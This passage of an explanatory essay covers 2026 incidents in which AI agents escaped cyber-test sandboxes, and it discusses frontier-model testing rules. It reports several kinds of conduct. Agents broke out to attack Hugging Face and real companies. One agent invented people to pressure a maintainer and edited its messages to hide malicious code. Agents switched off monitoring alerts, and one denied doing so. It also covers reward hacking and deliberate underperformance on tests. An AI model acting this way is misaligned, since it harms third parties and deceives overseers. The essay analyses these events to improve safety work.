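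People at Hugging Face also saw little sign of hostility. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent decided not to take part in the attack after reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious, according to a passage that a reader highlighted in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

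OpenAI had seen warning signs of much of this but hadn't recognised them. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't open some files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to break into the software store to reach the internet. It failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the store, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

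The agents' activity then crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand how much the messages between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

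### Open connections at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed had led to break-ins at three real organisations. All six were capture-the-flag challenges in simulated networks that belonged to Irregular, the company that later checked the Critical rating of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

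The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. A made-up company in the challenge shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. The third model, an internal research version, broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

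Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 challenges would have only a 4 per cent chance of seeing any such break-in. The runs weren't really independent, since four of the six used the same challenge, but a small testing programme could have had the same fault without its testers noticing.

AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and used virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems. The sandbox worked as designed, but AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and were aimed at real people and organisations.

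In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

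Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. This is consistent with the risk depending heavily on the model. But Mythos 5 acted this way unaided in fewer than nine runs, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

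The three organisations took very different amounts of time to notice.

| | Break-ins or other harmful actions began | Organisation noticed | What led it to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 July (11 July at Hugging Face) | 19 July, and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July | An alert about its own systems |
| Anthropic | April | 23 to 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a test machine |

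AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Hugging Face had announced its break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so other cases may have gone undetected. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions Google among the companies with later reports of AI misbehaviour.

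### What the investigators blamed

Impossible tasks appear in both OpenAI's and METR's accounts. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably unsolvable because the flaw in question can't be exploited. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

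$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Agents also work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to explore, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board in longer runs. AISI had a similar problem in some of its runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits. But some agents exceeded them even with the right instructions, so checking that every task is solvable would help but wouldn't be enough.

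OpenAI also blamed its own training. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding and so makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received the reward. OpenAI found that such cheating, and probing of the surrounding systems, became more common over the training that produced the research model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. If that is right, a better sandbox would hide the misalignment without fixing it.

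Anthropic saw its own cases mostly as operational failures, because the models had been told something false about where they were. Mythos 5 did consider whether it was on the real internet, and reasoned that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay". It rejected this possibility partly because it took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that somebody had staged them. The model behaved badly because it wrongly concluded that it was in a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

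Better instructions might have been an easy way to prevent some of this harm. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Testers have to switch off filters to measure a model's full ability, but they can still tell it what is off limits without weakening the test much. They also need a secure sandbox, because METR found agents that recognised the Hugging Face attack as out of scope and joined it anyway.

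Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that made the mistakes. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the investigation period and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that, except where the report said otherwise, these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern influenced some of its drafting choices. METR's remit did not cover the training runs, so the claim that training rewarded cheating rests on OpenAI's analysis alone.

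A critic in the forum discussion wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the American agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take months.

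### Pauses and training without the internet

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, tighter security and organisational changes. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

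OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model five days later. In August it paused training for two weeks and put its largest run on hold (see *How much time there is to prepare*). Under the rules for its wider monitoring, staff who receive a severe alert should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

The new arrangements had an early test on 20 September, when a research model got around a block on internet access and put questions to a public chatbot. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that OpenAI's staff received a top-priority alert in under 12 minutes and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later, but the model carried on for almost two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Detection was much better than in July, but the response still took far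 longer than OpenAI's rule allowed.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It said in a 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it had removed live internet access from all training of these models. It now trains them to browse and search using a stored copy of part of the web. Anthropic had cut off internet access for its internal evaluations about two weeks earlier, according to Clubic.

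During the pause, OpenAI red-teamed its own containment by having teams of agents, running on its strongest cyber models, try to break out of its research systems. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the effort used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines and hidden channels for communicating between machines. OpenAI used the findings to repair its own systems and contributed fixes to open-source software that many other companies use.

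They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. This is weaker than finding no route at all, and it depends on how well the monitors work. The day before OpenAI's statement, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In early October, two of OpenAI's agents had also weakened the monitoring during ordinary programming work. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed a monitoring component and then denied it. OpenAI said both had misread routine instructions as permission.

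Complete isolation isn't practical yet, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting the servers off entirely would practically require research teams to move into the data centres. OpenAI admits that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. It now runs a simulated attack before each major training run. This should help, but the attackers will usually be weaker than the model it is about to train.

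### Whether earlier practice helped

These incidents arguably support practicing containment early, because developers can learn it with the least harm while agents are too weak to exploit a mistake. At OpenAI in May, a failed break-in during a spreadsheet task did very little harm. Had the company treated it as a drill, it would have learned that the software store was a way out and that nobody had clear responsibility for stopping a run. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who built that monitoring already knew what had happened.

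However, the organisations had already practised a great deal. Anthropic had been running cyber evaluations since February 2025, 14 months before its earliest incident. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. AISI had measured AI's cyber abilities for about three years and had published its own tools for containing agents. A critic of early practice could reasonably ask whether more of it would have helped.

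Practice may even have made things worse by giving testers habits that were safe only with weak models. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". OpenAI similarly says its old controls struck a balance based on how it understood the threat at the time.

These failures seem to reflect stale habits more than a lack of skill, since the organizations already had the techniques they needed. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Anthropic or Irregular could have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. OpenAI had watched agents get out more than six weeks before the attack.

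These incidents don't mean that testing should have started later. A developer that ran its first cyber test in 2026 would have faced equally capable agents but had less experience of what can go wrong. Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept records of its old runs, and AISI had a security team that could shut everything down in an hour. Their experience probably limited the damage but didn't prevent it. OpenAI's agents had also misbehaved in ordinary training, so a company that avoided red teaming would still have needed a secure sandbox.

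A weak agent is a bad test of a sandbox because it won't find the holes, however many times it runs. A developer with only weak models could have hired people to try to break out, and could have held exercises in which staff had to stop a run within minutes. Both would have been possible in 2022, and both are closer to the skills that turned out to be missing than getting a chatbot to write something offensive.

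ARC's 2023 comparison was about an AI takeover, and nothing in these incidents came close to that. The comparison needs some adjustment for more ordinary harm, because tests can now be riskier than normal use. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their products would have blocked or flagged most of what happened, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released. Underestimating models was still a major cause, since it led the testers to leave security gaps. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

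The simple model of when to start can include accidents. If $a$ is the average monthly cost of accidents during early testing, the developer in the original example should start now when

$$L > 3\,(c + a)$$

While models are weak, $a$ is close to zero and the answer is the same as before. If accidents cost as much as the programme, the loss from being unprepared has to be 6 times the programme's cost instead of 3. Developers can't estimate $a$ from their past record, because it can rise sharply from one model to the next even when the sandbox stays the same. All the break-ins described here happened after February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity. A developer that reviewed its containment then would have had at least a month or two before the first break-in.

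## Rules that decide when a model must be tested

AISI admitted that it had kept relying on an old judgement about internet access after advances in models had made it outdated. Busy staff easily put off a review that has no due date, so developers and governments have written rules that set one. These rules require the developer to test when something easy to observe changes, such as the size of a training run or the date. The lead-time model instead weighs the cost of each test against the loss from being unprepared, which are harder to observe.

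A single test is not enough. CSET points out that a red-teaming exercise assesses a model at one moment, and that the result may change if the model, its safeguards or the people on the red team change.

### The first company rules

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with a quarter of the computation, a developer who switches to it and uses as much computation as before has increased effective compute fourfold. Anthropic estimated effective compute from measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

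The tests were half of what Anthropic called an "if-then" structure. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, then Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful models until it had put certain safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed to have models tested at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular uses.

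Two well-known models show how different these intervals are in practice. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The ratio is 23. Imagine that a single developer had gone from one to the other. If it tested at every $r$-fold increase, the number of tests would be

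$$n = \frac{\log 23}{\log r}, \text{ rounded down}$$

This uses raw compute, which only roughly approximates effective compute. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would have grown about 190-fold.

| Test at every | First used by | Tests by raw compute | Tests if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | OpenAI | 4 | 7 |
| Fourfold increase | Anthropic | 2 | 3 |
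| Sixfold increase | Google DeepMind | 1 | 2 |

Anthropic's three-month rule would have required seven tests over the same period, so most of the testing would have come from the calendar.

### Why compute is a poor trigger

A compute rule is easy to plan around, because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. But a model can become more dangerous with very little extra training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. Better tools can also unlock capabilities after training has ended.

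Anthropic anticipated this in 2023. Its policy required the stricter safeguards for any model that could reach the dangerous level after extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its original training. Work of that size would raise total compute by only about 1 per cent, so it would not trigger the test required after a fourfold increase. Anthropic therefore told testers to use its best elicitation techniques, and added tests every three months to account for techniques invented since the last test.

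Effective compute is meant to include improvements of this kind, but it is hard to measure. A measure based on how well a model predicts unseen text would miss some of them, because a model may learn to use a web browser well without predicting text any better. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, causes a different problem because the small model can gain much of the larger one's ability even though its own training run used little compute.

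Tests during a long training run can also underestimate what the finished model will be able to do. Anthropic promised to fine-tune models partway through training for these tests, and relied on a safety buffer to cover capabilities the tests might still miss.

### How a safety buffer works

A safety buffer puts the warning threshold below the danger threshold, so that a model triggers a warning before it becomes dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between tests.

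Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 100. In the worst case, the developer tests a model at 99 units and it passes. The next test comes at 396 units, where the alarm goes off with the model still below 600. If the developer tested only at every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792 units, after the crossing. With a buffer of $b$ and an interval of $r$, the growth left after the alarm is at least

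$$\frac{b}{r} = \frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example rate from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), growth of 1.5 times takes

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 9} \approx 2.2 \text{ months}$$

In the best case, a test happens exactly when the model reaches the alarm, and the developer has about ten months. Even then, the developer has less than the 18 months of building assumed in the lead-time model. A buffer can stop a developer from crossing the threshold without knowing it, but a developer that hasn't already started on safeguards will still have to stop training. Anthropic accepted this in 2023 and promised to pause if necessary and to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

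The buffer can also fail if people find better ways to use a model between tests. In the example, tools as useful as doubling effective compute would take the model from 396 units to the equivalent of 792, and it would cross the threshold before the alarm went off.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous. A tester can see that a model completed half the tasks, but can't tell from this whether six times as much effective compute would make it dangerous. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

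Developers have since built the caution into the standard of proof. Anthropic's 2024 revision required the company to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex both got stricter safeguards for this reason. The approach doesn't require an estimate of compute, but a company that wants to avoid the safeguards can persuade itself that it has ruled out the danger.

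### Testing by the calendar

Testing on fixed dates catches improvements that don't show up in compute, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to those dates. The interval between tests is hard to choose. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would be multiplied by about 1.6 in three months, 2.4 in six, and nearly 6 in a year.

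Short intervals between tests can make the tests less thorough. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Some of the best tests also take longer than three months. In Active Site's trial of beginners, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the results still had to be analysed after that.

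A calendar rule also sets test dates regardless of what has changed since the last test. The team repeats work on much the same model when little has changed, and a model can be released, widely used and replaced between two test dates when development is fast. Anthropic's 2024 wording partly addressed this by counting six months of accumulated improvements to a model after its initial training.

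Safety drills suit a fixed schedule better than some other kinds of practice do, because they mainly test the staff, who forget procedures and change jobs whether or not there is a new model. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for drills at least once a year, to build "muscle memory" for emergencies.

### Cheap tests first

A developer can test more often if most of the tests take little work. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to start with something like a multiple-choice test and move to a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well. OpenAI's 2025 framework is more formal. Every covered model goes through automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that indicate it may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by human experts or a laboratory study.

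The savings can be large. Suppose a developer produces 50 new versions of its models a year, one of them dangerous. A full test costs $1 million and a screening test $2,000 (all these figures are invented). The screen flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so the developer expects to run

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 49 = 10.7$$

full tests a year. With the screening, this costs about $10.8 million, compared with $50 million for testing every version fully. But the dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of never reaching a full test. If the full test also misses one dangerous model in ten, the chance of catching it falls from 90 per cent to 81.

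Screening tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every strong model scores high enough to be flagged, the screen no longer reduces the amount of further testing. Raising the score that triggers further testing reduces it again, but only by letting through models that the old score would have caught.

A model that deliberately does badly on a screening test can avoid the expensive test altogether. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise their patterns and adjust their answers. Its 2025 framework tells testers who find such behaviour either to overcome it or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do, but this helps only if they notice the behaviour. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. It would be sensible to include in these some models that the screening test had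 cleared, chosen at random so that nobody can prepare.

### Testing before release or internal use

OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing mainly to deployment. It requires testing for every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that OpenAI plans to release, and for agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance. It also requires testing when there is a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

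Smaller changes to a model usually don't require new tests. If a model has stayed below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for distilled or fine-tuned versions of it, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is reasonable for most versions, since testing every minor one would take time from testing the important ones. But OpenAI then has to suspect an increase before it looks for one, and AISI's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that such increases are easy to miss.

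A test just before release also comes when the company least wants bad news. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right about tests a computer can run, but automation helps much less when a virologist needs several hours to judge a model's advice.

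*On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, also warns that a company that learns mainly from releasing models may fail to anticipate a sudden jump in ability, when those lessons would matter most. It adds that staff can satisfy a list of requirements while ignoring its purpose.

Models can do harm before anyone proposes to deploy them, as OpenAI's research model did at Hugging Face. The 2025 framework let OpenAI test a model during development if its forecasts suggested a severe risk, but this again depended on someone anticipating the risk. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release.

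### From fixed numbers to judgement

All three companies have moved away from their original numbers. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists no compute interval. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promises regular tests and an alert designed to trigger before a model can reach a danger threshold between tests, but it gives no multiple of compute for when to test.

Anthropic kept the fourfold interval in 2024 but rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed before. If the more dangerous model is internal, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish its analysis.

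The rewrite also changed what happens after a bad result. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to delay in two situations:

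- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures, and its own aren't yet as good.

Anthropic would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. The argument is serious, but it makes the tests less valuable, because a developer that expects its competitors to continue now has a written reason not to act on a bad result.

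Relying on judgement suits a field in which the best tests change every few months, but it makes a company's conduct harder to check. Outsiders could use Epoch's estimates to work out roughly when a fourfold rule required a test, but they can't easily tell whether a new Anthropic model is "significantly more capable" than the last. Anthropic plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, though the review won't cover whether its conclusions were right.

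Companies have also repeatedly put off deciding what to do at the next level of danger. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level before training models that had reached the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in levels. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was still under way.

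### What the law requires

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including by running and documenting adversarial tests to identify and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer.

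The article doesn't say how often to test. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives some of the detail. Companies that sign choose when to run lighter tests during development, based for example on time or training compute, and carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

The code requires less of a company when its new model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks than a fully assessed earlier one, and the company must have no reason to expect new dangers from it. The company can then skip outside evaluators, for example. This saves scarce testers for the models that need them most, but a short benchmark can make two models look more alike than they are, as Cisco's tests of longer conversations showed.

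American states have mostly regulated developers' own safety policies. California requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly lets them choose the tests. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets both this law and the European code. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The law has therefore made OpenAI account for much smaller disasters than the company had chosen to track.

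Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Audits should make it harder for a company to skip tests it has promised. However, at the current pace, AI capabilities can advance a lot between annual audits, and an auditor may find little to criticize in a company that faithfully follows a weak policy.

These laws don't cover several kinds of model. A new model trained with as much computation as GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would be above the European threshold but below California's threshold of 10²⁶. One trained with as much as Grok-3 would be above both. California's main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Act doesn't cover models developed solely for scientific research, and most of its duties apply only once a model is on the market, which may be too late to prevent an accident during training.

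### Whether to exempt small developers

A testing rule that costs a large company a few per cent of its budget could put a small one out of business. Few small developers can afford a training run big enough to produce a dangerous model from scratch, so if all of them had to hire red teams, most of the tests would find nothing dangerous. The requirement would also protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that outside bodies avoid creating unnecessary work for smaller developers when deciding who must provide a safety analysis.

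The argument is weaker for a company that starts from someone else's model. A company with ten employees and almost no revenue may be able to remove the safeguards from a strong open model or train it further on hacking. AISI found that open models were only months behind closed ones in cyber tests, so such a company could soon be working with dangerous capabilities.

A better exemption would depend on what the model can do. A small developer could run a few cheap tests and face no further requirements while the scores stayed well below those of models known to be dangerous. A thousand runs would cost about $450 at the per-run price in *StealthBench*. These tests might miss something, but an exemption based on revenue requires no testing.

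### Testing open models before release

The developer of a closed model can retest it later, add a filter or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model), the developer can no longer filter or withdraw those copies. A mistake in testing is then permanent, which is a strong reason to require a thorough test before release, whatever the size of the company.

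The test also has to be harder when the weights are released, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model. Testers have to fine-tune it too, to find out what it could do after such changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats releasing the weights as a change that may require a new assessment, and suggests including fine-tuning in the tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required dangerous models to withstand expert red teaming in whatever form the company released them, and warned that this might be impossible if the weights were public, because fine-tuning could easily remove the safeguards.

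Later improvements call for a larger safety buffer too. Suppose better tools double a model's effective compute each year (an invented rate). A developer that retests a closed model every six months needs a buffer of about

$$2^{0.5} \approx 1.4$$

to cover the time until the next test. For an open model that people will go on using for three years, the only test that can still prevent release has to cover the whole period, and the buffer must be

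$$2^3 = 8$$

Strict tests can limit the benefits of open models. Researchers outside the large companies rely on them to study how models fail, and small businesses can adapt them without a supplier's permission. For a model far below every danger threshold, these benefits easily justify release after a modest test.

A developer might also argue that releasing a dangerous open model does little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. In 2023 Anthropic rejected this argument for its own models, saying it would lead to a race to the bottom. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI may do this only if it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. An open release could hardly meet the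 last condition if the competitor still ran its model behind filters, since people who download the weights decide which safeguards to keep.
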